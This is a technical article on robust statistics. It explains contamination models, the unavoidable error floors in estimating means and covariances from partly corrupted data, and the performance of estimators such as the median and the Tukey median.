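# The unavoidable error in estimating means and covariances from partly poisoned data

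## Contaminated samples and how estimation error is measured

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data do not come from the assumed source. The stray data may be accidental, caused by a broken sensor, a typing error, or a subpopulation that nobody accounted for in a medical study. They may also be deliberate, as in data poisoning, where someone plants false examples in the training data of a machine-learning system. Researchers usually cover both cases by assuming that an adversary controls a fraction ε of the data set, called the contamination fraction, and uses it to do as much harm as possible. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* concedes that this assumption may be too pessimistic for real errors, but a method that works against such an adversary also works when the errors are accidental.

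The goal is to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data. Both are basic statistics, and many other procedures, such as linear regression and the gradient steps that train a neural network, involve estimating a mean. When some samples are contaminated, part of the error in both estimates remains no matter how many samples the estimator has. The size of that part depends on ε, the assumptions about the clean data, and what the adversary is allowed to do.

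### Means, variances and the distance between distributions

A data point is a list of d numbers, or a vector in d dimensions. The mean vector μ lists the average of each coordinate. If the points record the height and weight of adults, μ might be (170 cm, 70 kg). The covariance matrix Σ is a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal. The entry in row i and column j measures how coordinates i and j vary together, and it is positive for height and weight because taller people tend to be heavier.

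For most of what follows, variance along a direction matters more than any single entry of the covariance matrix Σ. Projecting each point x onto a vector v of length 1 gives the number v·x, and the variance of these numbers is vᵀΣv. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal where both increase together and 0.2 along the other diagonal. The cloud of points is long and thin, although neither coordinate shows this by itself. When Σ is the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the variance is 1 in every direction and the cloud is round.

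Gaussian data, written N(μ, Σ), follow a bell curve along every direction. Along any given direction, about one point in 20 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, and about one in 370 lies more than three away. Sub-Gaussian data need only have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's in every direction. A fair coin flip scored as +1 or −1 is sub-Gaussian, since it has mean 0, variance 1 and no values beyond 1. Daily stock returns generally aren't, because occasional crashes make their tails too heavy. The sub-Gaussian class is much wider than the Gaussian one and includes lopsided distributions, which will matter later.

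The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01. *Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, uses a pair of coins like this to explain an equivalent definition, based on the fact that one can toss the two coins jointly so that they disagree only 1% of the time. In general, if two distributions are at distance ε, one can draw samples from them in pairs whose members differ with probability ε. Statisticians call such a pairing a coupling. It makes this distance suitable for studying contaminated data, because data at distance ε from clean data can be treated as clean data in which each point has an ε chance of error.

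Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues showed in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) that the total variation distance between two Gaussians with identity covariance and slightly different means is about 0.4 times the distance between the means, in any number of dimensions. Shifting such a Gaussian by a tenth of a standard deviation therefore changes the probability of every event by at most about 0.04.

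### What the adversary may do

Points from the clean distribution D are inliers, and points that the adversary places are outliers, whether or not they look unusual. The fraction ε of outliers must stay below one half, because an adversary with half the data can make two quite different clean distributions produce the same samples.

Huber contamination takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. Every sample comes independently from the mixture

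X = (1 − ε)D + εE,

where E is any distribution the adversary likes. With probability 1 − ε a sample is clean, and otherwise it comes from E. This adversary can only add points.

Under total variation contamination, the samples come independently from any distribution X within total variation distance ε of D. Equivalently,

X = D − εL + εE,

where L describes what the adversary cuts out of D and E what it puts there instead. Removal does harm of its own. Cutting the top 5% off a standard one-dimensional Gaussian moves its mean from 0 to about −0.11, without a single strange value in the data. Still, an adversary can only remove points that are there, so removal alone usually does less damage than addition.

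Strong contamination starts with n independent draws from D. The adversary inspects all n points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Because its choices can depend on the whole sample, the points the estimator receives need not be independent.

From weakest to strongest, the three adversaries are Huber, total variation and strong. The textbook chapter compares them by whether one can simulate another. If one adversary can reproduce whatever another does, any method that withstands the first also withstands the second. A total variation adversary can imitate a Huber adversary with the same ε because the Huber mixture lies within distance ε of D. A strong adversary can imitate a total variation adversary using the coupling above. It draws each clean point's partner from X and replaces the clean point with its partner wherever the two differ.

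The number of differing pairs is random and sometimes exceeds εn, so the strong adversary needs a budget slightly above ε and a large enough sample. The excess is small. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.05, the count is about 500, give or take 22. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019; first appeared in 2016) avoids the need for a larger budget by letting the number of replacements be random.

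Names for contamination models vary between papers. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) uses "strong contamination model" for an adversary that sees (1 − ε)n clean points and then adds εn of its own, without removing any. It notes that a 2016 paper by the same authors dealt with a stronger adversary that could do both. Most later work uses the term for the adversary that both adds and removes points, including the surveys *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) and *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024). Anyone who reads an error bound "under strong contamination" has to check which adversary is meant, because *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* proves its best guarantees only for an adversary that adds points.

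Bahng and Zhang also give "Huber contamination" as another name for strong contamination, although almost no one else uses the term that way. "Oblivious" has at least three meanings. In the 2016 paper, it describes the total variation adversary. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), it describes an adversary that fixes which samples to corrupt, and how, before seeing any of them. In the MIT notes, it describes one that looks at each sample separately. The distinctions themselves are standard, however, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) still uses adversaries that add samples, remove them or do both, each with an adaptive version that sees the data first.

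### Sampling error and contamination bias

The error of an estimated mean is the Euclidean distance between the estimate and μ. This is a natural choice for Gaussians with identity covariance because, when two means are close, the total variation distance between the distributions is about 0.4 times the distance between the means.

Error in a covariance estimate should be measured relative to the true covariance, because being wrong by 1 matters much more when the true variance is 0.5 than when it is 1,000. The relative Frobenius error of an estimate Σ̂ of the true covariance Σ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of Σ^(-1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(-1/2) − I. In one dimension, with a true variance of 4 and an estimate of 5, it is 5/4 − 1 = 0.25. If this error is small, two Gaussians with the same mean and covariances Σ and Σ̂ are also close in total variation distance.

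Suppose first that all the data are clean and come from N(μ, I). Each coordinate of the sample mean has variance 1/n, so the expected squared error over all d coordinates is d/n, and the typical error is about √(d/n). No estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 points give an error of about 0.1, and a million points give about 0.01. This is sampling error, and it approaches zero as n grows.

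Contamination adds a second term to the error, which Kamath calls the "cost of contamination". For example, the median of one-dimensional Gaussian data has error of order 1/√n + ε under strong contamination. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at n = 400 when ε = 0.05. Beyond that point, extra data reduce the error less and less, because the first term goes to zero while the second stays fixed.

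For a particular estimator, the second term might just reflect a poor choice of method. The error floor is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee with unlimited data and computation, given ε and the assumptions on the clean data. For one-dimensional Gaussian data, the median comes within a constant factor of this floor. In high dimensions, the obvious methods have errors far above it.

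### Why simple remedies fail in many dimensions

A single corrupted point can shift the sample mean by any amount. For example, replacing one of 1,000 readings near zero with 1,000,000 moves the mean to about 1,000, and a more extreme value moves it further. Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a model to data, has the same problem, because for Gaussian data with known covariance its estimate of the mean is the sample mean.

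Discarding points far from the rest before averaging removes the million-unit outlier, but in high dimensions the cutoff must be large. The squared distance of a clean point from μ is the sum of d squared coordinate differences, each averaging 1, so the distance is close to √d. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all clean points from N(μ, I) lie between 98 and 102 units from μ. A pruning rule that keeps the clean data must therefore keep everything within about 100 units of μ.

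The adversary can put its whole share of the data at that distance, all in one direction. Each outlier passes the test, and together they move the mean by ε√d. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the shift is one standard deviation, a hundred times ε. Diakonikolas and Kane note that outliers scattered over the shell in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean points but hardly matter, because their effects on the mean largely cancel. The damage comes from outliers that line up. In this example, they raise the variance along their common direction from 1 to about 100, the kind of increase that the filter, an algorithm developed in 2016, is designed to detect.

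Medians that are easy to compute do no better. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. An adversary can shift each of these medians by about 1.25ε, and it can use the same points to shift all of them, by making each outlier large in every coordinate. These errors combine across d coordinates to a distance of about 1.25ε√d. In the running example this is 1.25, slightly worse than pruning.

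The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. It is where the forces balance if every data point pulls with the same strength, regardless of distance, so a single wild value has limited influence. Now suppose a fraction ε of the points lie far away in one direction, and the estimate moves a distance t toward them. The clean points pull it back, but they are about √d away and mostly off to the side, so each contributes only about t/√d in the opposite direction. The forces balance when t is roughly ε√d. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) proved a bound of this order for a Gaussian with no spread in the direction of the attack. The textbook chapter includes the case of N(μ, I) as an exercise, with the same answer.

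These are worst cases. In four dimensions √d is only 2, and any of the three methods would be adequate. But the factor grows without limit as d increases, so an amount of contamination that is harmless in a few dimensions can ruin an estimate in thousands.

The breakdown point, a classical measure of robustness, is the smallest fraction of contamination that can drive an estimator's error to infinity. It does not measure how the error grows with dimension. The coordinate-wise median has the best possible breakdown point, one half, in any dimension. The Tukey median, a point that lies deep inside the data from every direction, breaks down at one third when the adversary adds points to Gaussian data, but its error does not grow with the dimension as the coordinate-wise median's does. However, computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, which makes it impractical beyond a handful of dimensions.

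### From the 1960s to 2016

The systematic study of these questions began in the 1960s with John Tukey and Peter Huber. Over the following decades, statisticians established most of the limits on what any estimator could achieve, but for high-dimensional data they had to choose between methods whose error grew with the dimension and methods whose running time grew exponentially with it. In a 1997 retrospective that Kamath quotes, Huber asked for a practical method that could handle a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns, and said this seemed to rule out all the recent proposals. Two groups independently overcame this tradeoff in 2016. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension; for the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance, the error due to contamination is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), a logarithmic factor above the best possible.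 Lai and colleagues achieved an error that grows only with √(log d), for a wider range of distributions, and reported that their program processed 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

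## Why more data cannot remove the error

Enough samples determine the distribution they come from to any accuracy. When an adversary controls part of the data, that distribution is the contaminated one, but the goal is to estimate the clean one. If contamination can turn two clean distributions with different means into the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them, and any estimate of the mean is wrong for at least one of them.

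### Two clean distributions that produce the same data

Suppose an adversary controls 5% of a long series of coin tosses, and the coin is either fair or lands heads 55.26% of the time. If the coin is fair, the adversary contributes only heads, and the series has 0.95 × 50% + 5% = 52.5% heads. If the coin is biased, the adversary contributes only tails, and the series has 0.95 × 55.26% = 52.5% heads. The tosses are independent either way, so the two series have the same distribution. Even a billion tosses would not show which coin was used, although they would give a very precise estimate of the 52.5%. The guess with the smallest worst-case error for the coin's probability of heads is the midpoint, 52.63%, which is wrong by 2.63 percentage points in both cases.

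Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the same trick works under Huber contamination for any two distributions P₁ and P₂ whose total variation distance is δ = ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05 this is 0.0526, the distance between the two coins. The proof splits each distribution into a part that both share and a part that only one has:

P₁ = (1 − δ)C + δQ₁

P₂ = (1 − δ)C + δQ₂

C is the overlap of the two distributions, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. Q₁ is whatever P₁ has in excess of P₂, and Q₂ is the reverse. The adversary then gives each distribution what it lacks, adding Q₂ to P₁ and Q₁ to P₂:

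(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₂ = (1 − 2ε)C + εQ₁ + εQ₂ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₁.

Both sides agree because (1 − ε)(1 − δ) = 1 − 2ε and (1 − ε)δ = ε. The threshold comes from the second equation. Clean data make up only 1 − ε of the mixture, so the excess δ shrinks to (1 − ε)δ, and the adversary has exactly enough points to match it. If the two distributions are closer than δ, the adversary has points left over and can add them identically in both cases.

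Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, so does any estimator's output. If the two means are 2α apart, every estimate is at least α away from at least one of them. So in at least one of the cases, an error of α or more occurs at least half the time. The same bound holds for estimators that make random choices.

The argument also requires that the clean data could have come from either distribution. Someone who could rule out the biased coin beforehand would avoid this error. The unavoidable error therefore depends on how far apart the means of two permitted distributions can be when the distributions are close. Statisticians call the largest such gap the modulus of continuity. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses it to bound the minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator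 can guarantee with a given number of samples, up to constant factors. In all the covariance problems the paper studies, this rate is the larger of the rate for clean data and the modulus of continuity at distance ε/(1 − ε), so making two distributions look alike is essentially the worst the adversary can do in those problems.

An adversary that can also remove points is stronger. Under total variation contamination, it only needs a distribution within distance ε of both clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, and their average qualifies whenever the two lie within 2ε of each other. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, use this average and check that the attack also works on a finite sample with a fixed budget. The adversary uses a coupling to turn the clean points into draws from the average, and leaves the data unchanged in the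 unlikely event that the replacements would exceed its budget.

### The floor for a Gaussian mean

To apply this to Gaussian data, let the clean distributions be N(−α, 1) and N(α, 1), with densities p₁ and p₂. The larger the α at which the adversary can still make them look alike, the larger the unavoidable error.

A Huber adversary only adds points, so the density of the contaminated data must be at least (1 − ε)p₁ and at least (1 − ε)p₂ everywhere. The lowest curve above both p₁ and p₂ is their maximum. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use the normalised maximum as the common target,

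f(x) = max{p₁(x), p₂(x)} / η,

where η is the area under the maximum. To the right of zero p₂ is the larger density, and to the left p₁ is. Each side has area Φ(α), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x, so η = 2Φ(α). The adversary can reach f from either starting point if 1/η is at least 1 − ε, that is, if

2Φ(α) ≤ 1/(1 − ε).

For small α, Φ(α) is about 1/2 + α/√(2π). Substituting this gives α ≈ √(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25ε. For ε = 0.05, the approximation gives 0.063 standard deviations, and the exact solution is 0.066. If the data were adult heights with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the unavoidable error would be almost half a centimetre.

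The outliers in this construction are ordinary points. If the clean data come from N(−0.066, 1), the adversary's points all lie to the right of zero, with a mean of 1.25. About three quarters fall between 0.5 and 2, and about 1% lie beyond 3. The contaminated density has a faint kink at zero, where the two half-bells meet, but the kink is there whichever distribution was the clean one, so finding it would not help identify the clean distribution.

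If the adversary may also remove points, the two Gaussians can be at distance 2ε instead of ε/(1 − ε). Their distance is 2Φ(α) − 1, so the floor is approximately √(2π)·ε, or 2.5ε, which is twice as large as before. At ε = 0.05 this is 0.125 standard deviations (0.126 without the approximation), or nearly 0.9 cm in the example of heights. Diakonikolas and colleagues reach the same leading constant using the standard Gaussian N(0, 1) as the common target, which lies within ε of both N(−α, 1) and N(α, 1) when α is about √(2π)·ε. In that version the contaminated data are exactly Gaussian with variance 1 and have no kink, so testing whether they look Gaussian would not reveal the contamination.

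Both floors are proportional to ε because the clean data are exactly Gaussian. For the wider class of sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, the floor is of order ε√(log(1/ε)).

### Why the median is optimal in one dimension

The median's worst case is easy to find, since only the order of the points matters. Under Huber contamination the adversary does most damage by putting all its outliers on one side, say the right. Everything below the median is then clean, so the median b satisfies

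(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2,

an equation that Loh derives in a set of lecture notes. It is the equation for the floor again, with b in place of α. With unlimited data, the median's worst-case error under Huber contamination is thus exactly the floor, 0.066 at ε = 0.05. Huber had already shown in 1964 that no estimator that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias.

The median is also optimal when the adversary replaces points. Changing 5% of a sample can move the median only as far as the 45th or 55th percentile of the original points. For a standard Gaussian, these percentiles are −0.126 and 0.126, and 0.126 is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve under total variation contamination. Finite samples add a small sampling error. When the adversary only adds points, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the leading term of the error, √(π/2)·ε, stays the same even if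 the adversary sees the clean points first.

An outlier at 1,000,000 moves the median no further than one at 1.5, so extreme outliers harm the median no more than well-hidden ones. A single extreme value can ruin the sample mean, but with the well-hidden outliers described above, its error would also be 0.066.

All this relies on the clean data having the same mean and median, as a Gaussian does. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their results extend to symmetric sub-Gaussian distributions that are smooth enough near the centre, for which the median is still a good estimate of the mean.

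### The same order of error in any dimension

Adding dimensions cannot reduce the minimum error. Two Gaussians with identity covariance whose means differ only in the first coordinate are just as hard to tell apart in 10,000 dimensions as in one, because the other coordinates carry no information about the difference. The minimum error also increases by at most a constant factor as dimensions are added, because the error of the Tukey median does not grow with the number of dimensions.

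The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest fraction of the data that a hyperplane through it can leave on one side. A point outside the data cloud has depth 0, because some hyperplane through it has all the data on one side.

Its worst-case error for Gaussian data takes only a few lines to bound. With clean data, every half-space bounded by a hyperplane through the true mean μ holds half the data, so μ has depth 1/2. Added outliers reduce this to (1 − ε)/2 at worst, and the Tukey median is at least as deep as μ. Suppose that it lies a distance t from μ, and consider the half-space beyond it, facing away from μ. This half-space holds a fraction 1 − Φ(t) of the clean data and, at most, all the outliers. For the depth to be large enough,

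(1 − ε)(1 − Φ(t)) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2,

and rearranging gives

Φ(t) ≤ (1 + ε) / (2(1 − ε)).

This bound does not depend on the dimension. *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median* (Chen and Tyler, 2002) derives the exact worst-case bias, which equals the bound in two or more dimensions. At ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.132, about twice the one-dimensional floor. It is larger because in the plane the adversary can arrange the data so that no point is deeper than (1 − ε)/2, while on a line some point always has depth 1/2, however bad the contamination. At ε = 1/3 the right-hand side reaches 1 and the bound becomes infinite, which gives the breakdown point of one third mentioned earlier.

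According to *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020), an adversary does the most damage to the Tukey median by placing all the bad points at a single location. This holds when the clean distribution is halfspace-symmetric, meaning that every half-space containing the centre has at least half the probability. Gaussian data has this symmetry, and the Tukey median works very well on it. Without the symmetry, the breakdown point drops to 1/(d + 1), or about 1% in 100 dimensions, so the Tukey median is risky for lopsided data.

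A finite sample adds sampling error. Chen and colleagues prove that for Huber contamination with ε below 1/5, the Tukey median's squared error is at most a constant times the larger of d/n and ε², plus a small term for the required confidence. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every estimator, so the Tukey median's error, of order ε + √(d/n), is the best possible up to a constant. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) links this result to Chen and Tyler's formula.

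The Tukey median can tolerate on the order of √(nd) outliers before they add more error than sampling does, while the coordinate-wise median can tolerate only on the order of √n. With n = 10,000 points in d = 100 dimensions, that is about 1,000 outliers for the Tukey median and 100 for the coordinate-wise median, ignoring constants.

### Computing such an estimate, and the extra factor of √2

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more direct method that is easier to analyse than the Tukey median but just as impractical in high dimensions. It uses a net of directions, a finite set dense enough that every direction is close to one of them. The method projects the data onto each direction in the net, takes the median of each projection, and combines the medians by solving a large linear program. With a number of samples of order d/ε², the error is of order ε. However, the net needs 2^(O(d)) directions.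 If the number only doubled with each added dimension, 100 dimensions would require about 10³⁰ medians.

Diakonikolas and colleagues work out the constant for an adversary that only adds points. Let β be the one-dimensional error, about √(π/2)·ε. Along each direction in a finite net, the median confines the true mean μ to a slab of width 2β, so μ lies in the intersection of all the slabs, which is a convex body. Any two points in this body are at most 2β apart (slightly more if the net is coarse), because the net contains a direction close to that of the line between them, and the slab for that direction has width 2β.

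A body of diameter 2β need not fit inside a ball of radius β. If it always did, the ball's centre would lie within β of every point in the body, and the method would match the floor. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 2β, for example, needs a circle of radius about 1.15β to enclose it. In higher dimensions the triangle becomes a simplex and the ratio of this radius to β grows, but Heinrich Jung's 1901 theorem shows that the ratio never exceeds √2 for any body of diameter 2β. Taking the centre of the smallest enclosing ball as the estimate therefore gives an error of at most √2·β = √π·ε, or about 1.77ε.

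This is better than the Tukey median's worst case, which is about 2.5ε for small ε. The lower bound is still the one-dimensional 1.25ε, which is smaller by a factor of √2, and the paper does not determine where between the two the true high-dimensional constant lies. The gap hardly matters for most purposes. At ε = 0.05, the bounds are 0.063 and 0.089.

When Gaussian data vary more in some directions than in others, the dimension d can overstate the sampling error. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, prove a bound for any covariance under strong contamination, again optimal up to constants. The bound replaces d with the effective rank, the sum of the variances divided by the largest one. If one coordinate has variance 1 and 999 others have variance 0.001, the effective rank is about 2, and the sampling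 error is close to that of a two-dimensional problem. The contamination term is ε times the standard deviation in the direction of largest variance, because the adversary can shift the mean furthest in that direction without being noticed.

### Knowing roughly where the mean is

Prior knowledge of the mean can make estimation much easier. In genetics, for example, a researcher comparing two groups of patients may expect only a few of 10,000 genes to differ. But such knowledge does not necessarily limit what an adversary can do.

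Prasadan and Neykov (2024), in *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints*, answer this for a large family of constraints. They assume that the mean lies in a known star-shaped set K, which has a centre from which a straight line to any other point of K stays inside K. Convex sets qualify, and so does the set of vectors with at most s nonzero coordinates. The adversary is a strong one, and ε stays below one half by some fixed margin. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, the smallest worst-case expected squared error is, up to constants,

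max(η*², σ²ε²),

or the squared diameter of K if that is smaller. Here η* is the sampling error, and it depends on the shape of K. It is the largest η for which

nη²/σ² ≤ log M(η),

where M(η) is the largest number of points of K that fit in a ball of radius η, centred in K, while keeping a distance of at least η/c from one another, for a large constant c. The left side measures roughly how much n samples reveal about which of these points is the true mean, and the right side how much one needs to know to pick it out. Without any constraint, log M(η) is proportional to d, which gives back the usual squared error σ²d/n. For means with at most s nonzero coordinates, it falls to about σ²s·log(1 + d/s)/n.

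The contamination term σ²ε² is the same as before, whatever the shape of K. The adversary can produce it if K contains two possible means at a distance of order σε. Prasadan and Neykov show that a star-shaped set always contains a line segment at least a third as long as its diameter, so K contains such a pair unless it is so small that any point in it would be a good enough estimate.

As a result, contamination matters relatively more when good prior knowledge is available. With a million samples in 10,000 dimensions, σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the sampling error without a constraint is 0.1, ignoring constants, which is more than the 0.05 due to contamination. If only ten coordinates can be nonzero, the sampling error drops to about 0.008, and nearly all the remaining error comes from contamination.

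The estimator that reaches this rate is impractical to compute. It builds a tree of ever finer grids of candidate means and holds a tournament at each level. In each match, the candidate closer to more of the data points wins. This again uses the median, because the winner is the candidate on the same side of the midpoint as the median of the data projected onto the line through the two candidates.

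*Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (Peng, Prasadan and Neykov, 2026) extends the result to noise with only a finite variance, given enough samples. The sampling term again depends on the shape of K, while the assumptions about the noise determine the contamination term.

### As the contamination fraction approaches one half

The approximations 1.25ε and 2.5ε hold for small ε. The exact equations hold for ε up to one half and give the following one-dimensional error floors, in standard deviations of the clean Gaussian data.

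| ε | Huber contamination | Total variation contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |
| 0.499 | 2.88 | 3.09 |

The floor goes to infinity as ε approaches 1/2, but very slowly. Even when clean points outnumber outliers by only 501 to 499, the median is off by at most about three standard deviations. The growth is slow because distant Gaussians overlap so little. An adversary who adds and removes points can make two clean distributions look alike only if they share at least 1 − 2ε of their probability. The overlap of N(−α, 1) and N(α, 1) shrinks roughly like e^(−α²/2), so α can grow only like √(2 log(1/(1 − 2ε))).

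Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, build an algorithm on this idea of overlap. Its error is of order √(log(1/(1 − 2ε))) in any dimension, plus the usual √(d/n), and they prove that this dependence on ε is the best possible near one half. The method uses polynomial equations that any plausible set of clean points must satisfy, and solves a relaxed version of them. The number of samples and the running time both have an exponent proportional to log(1/(1 − 2ε)), so they increase as ε approaches one half. The algorithm is still slow, but it is much faster than one that takes time exponential in d.

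The unavoidable error grows much faster as ε approaches 1/2 if the clean data may have heavy tails. Chen and colleagues show that if the clean data are known only to have variance at most σ² in every direction, the best possible error is of order σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). Ignoring constants, this is 5σ at ε = 0.49 and 16σ at ε = 0.499, while the minimum error for Gaussian data rises only from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations.

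Sampling error gets worse near one half as well. Peng and Neykov cover the whole range of ε below one half, with or without a star-shaped constraint, and find that n contaminated samples are worth only about n(1 − 2ε) clean ones. Without a constraint, the squared error is of the order of the larger of

σ²d/(n(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε²·log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

With 10,000 samples and ε = 0.49, the effective sample size is 200. In 100 dimensions, the sampling error is then about 0.7 standard deviations instead of 0.1. At ε = 0.05, the effective sample size is still 9,000, so the sampling error barely increases.

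The adversary behind this result may replace k = εn points. It leaves n − 2k points unchanged and uses them, with a prior over candidate means, to compute a posterior distribution. It draws a decoy mean from this posterior. It then pairs up the other 2k points and replaces one point in each pair, chosen by a coin toss, with a draw from the Gaussian centred on the decoy. Each pair now contains one point from the true distribution and one from the decoy distribution, in random order. The pairs therefore favour neither mean, and only the n − 2k unchanged points help to decide between them.

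These floors depend on the adversary's freedom to choose the distribution of its outliers. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, study a setting that restricts this freedom. Thousands of hypothesis tests each yield a score. Most scores come from a common Gaussian, and up to k come from Gaussians with the same variance but other means. In this model, the error in estimating the common mean can go to zero as n grows, provided that n/2 − k grows faster than √n. With ε fixed at 0.49, for instance, more data eventually remove the error. The outliers have the same Gaussian noise as the other scores, which prevents an adversary from giving them the precise distribution needed to make two different means look the same.

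## How the floor depends on what is assumed about the clean data

The Gaussian floors of 1.25ε and 2.5ε apply when everything about the clean distribution is known except its location. People seldom know that much about real data. Weaker assumptions raise the floor because they allow more distributions, including some that are hard to distinguish even though their means are far apart. With 5% contamination and a standard deviation of 1, the floor is 0.07 for Gaussian data under Huber contamination and more than 0.2 if only the variance is known. Without any assumptions, the error can be arbitrarily large.

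### The largest gap between two permitted means

Under total variation contamination, no estimator can guarantee an error below m/2. Here m is the modulus of continuity, the largest gap between the means of two permitted distributions within total variation distance 2ε of each other.

A simple method guarantees an error of at most m. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) takes it from 1988 work by the statisticians David Donoho and Richard Liu. The method finds the permitted distribution closest to the contaminated one and reports its mean, which doesn't require knowing ε. The clean distribution is permitted and lies within ε of the contaminated one, so the closest permitted distribution does too. The clean and chosen distributions are therefore at most 2ε apart, and their means differ by at most m.

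The floor therefore lies between m/2 and m, and one can find it, up to a factor of two, by studying clean distributions alone.

Without any assumption about the clean data, m is infinite. For example, moving 1% of a standard Gaussian's probability to the value 1,000,000 changes the distribution by only 0.01 in total variation distance, but it moves the mean from 0 to about 10,000.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions whose means are very easy to find until an adversary interferes. Each distribution gives probability ε to a single value x, spreads the rest continuously over other values, and has mean x. With clean data, one can draw samples until a value repeats. That value must be x, the mean, because two draws from the continuous part never coincide. But an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can change every copy of x to another value y, arbitrarily far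 away, so that y repeats instead. The other samples do not help, because nothing limits the tails of the continuous part, and a tiny share of very distant values can put its mean anywhere.

### Resilience

In both examples, a small share of the probability has a large effect on the mean. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) introduces a condition that rules this out. A distribution is (ρ, ε)-resilient if deleting any part that has probability at most ε, and rescaling the rest, moves the mean by at most ρ. A data set is (ρ, ε)-resilient if deleting any set of up to a fraction ε of its points moves its mean by at most ρ.

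A more obvious condition is that all clean points lie within some fixed distance of each other. This leads to an error of order ε times that distance, but in high dimensions the distance is usually large. For example, two points whose 10,000 coordinates are each 0 or 1 can be 100 apart, yet deleting any 5% of all such points moves their mean by less than 0.07.

Resilience is enough for estimation because two nearby distributions share most of their probability. If they are at most 2ε apart, deleting at most 2ε of either one leaves their overlap. If both are (ρ, 2ε)-resilient, the mean of the overlap is within ρ of each of their means, so the two means are at most 2ρ apart. The largest gap m is therefore at most 2ρ, and so is the floor.

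Steinhardt and colleagues apply the same idea to a data set. Suppose an adversary adds 50 outliers to 950 clean points that form a resilient set. The estimator searches for any 950 points that are resilient and reports their mean. It may not find the original 950, but any two sets of 950 points out of 1,000 share at least 900. Deleting the unshared points removes at most 50 of the 950, or 5.3%, from either set. Because both sets are resilient, their means are close to the mean of the shared points and hence to each other. In general, the fraction deleted is at most ε/(1 − ε), which also appears in the Gaussian floor under Huber contamination. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 950 points from 1,000, so the argument shows that the data contain enough information but does not give a practical algorithm.

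To calculate ρ for a given distribution, one only needs its tails. The deletion that moves the mean furthest in some direction removes the most extreme points on the opposite side. Steinhardt and colleagues use this to show that, in any one direction, the largest possible shift is

ρ = ε/(1 − ε) × (average distance from the mean, along that direction, of the most extreme fraction ε).

For a standard Gaussian, the top 5% of values average 2.06, and multiplying by 0.05/0.95 gives a shift of 0.109.

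### Cutting one tail off a Gaussian

This deletion also gives a lower bound for sub-Gaussian data. Diakonikolas and colleagues start with N(0, 1) and form two clean distributions, one by cutting off the right tail and the other by cutting off the left. If each cut removes 5%, the means are −0.109 and +0.109. A Huber adversary with ε = 0.05 can add back the missing tail, which produces N(0, 1) in both cases. Every estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.109 in one of them. The floor for exactly Gaussian data under the same contamination is 0.066.

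At ε = 0.01, cutting the tail moves the mean by 0.027, compared with a Gaussian floor of 0.013. The ratio has risen from 1.6 to 2.1, and it keeps rising as ε falls because the cutoff moves outwards. For small ε, the top fraction ε of a Gaussian lies roughly √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations from the mean, so removing it shifts the mean by about ε√(2 log(1/ε)). This is the source of the logarithm. The ratio grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 4 when one point in a million is an outlier.

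Shifting a Gaussian changes its density near the centre as well as in the tails. Most of the changed probability lies within two standard deviations of the centre, so it affects the mean less than in the truncated pair, where all the probability that differs lies far from the centre.

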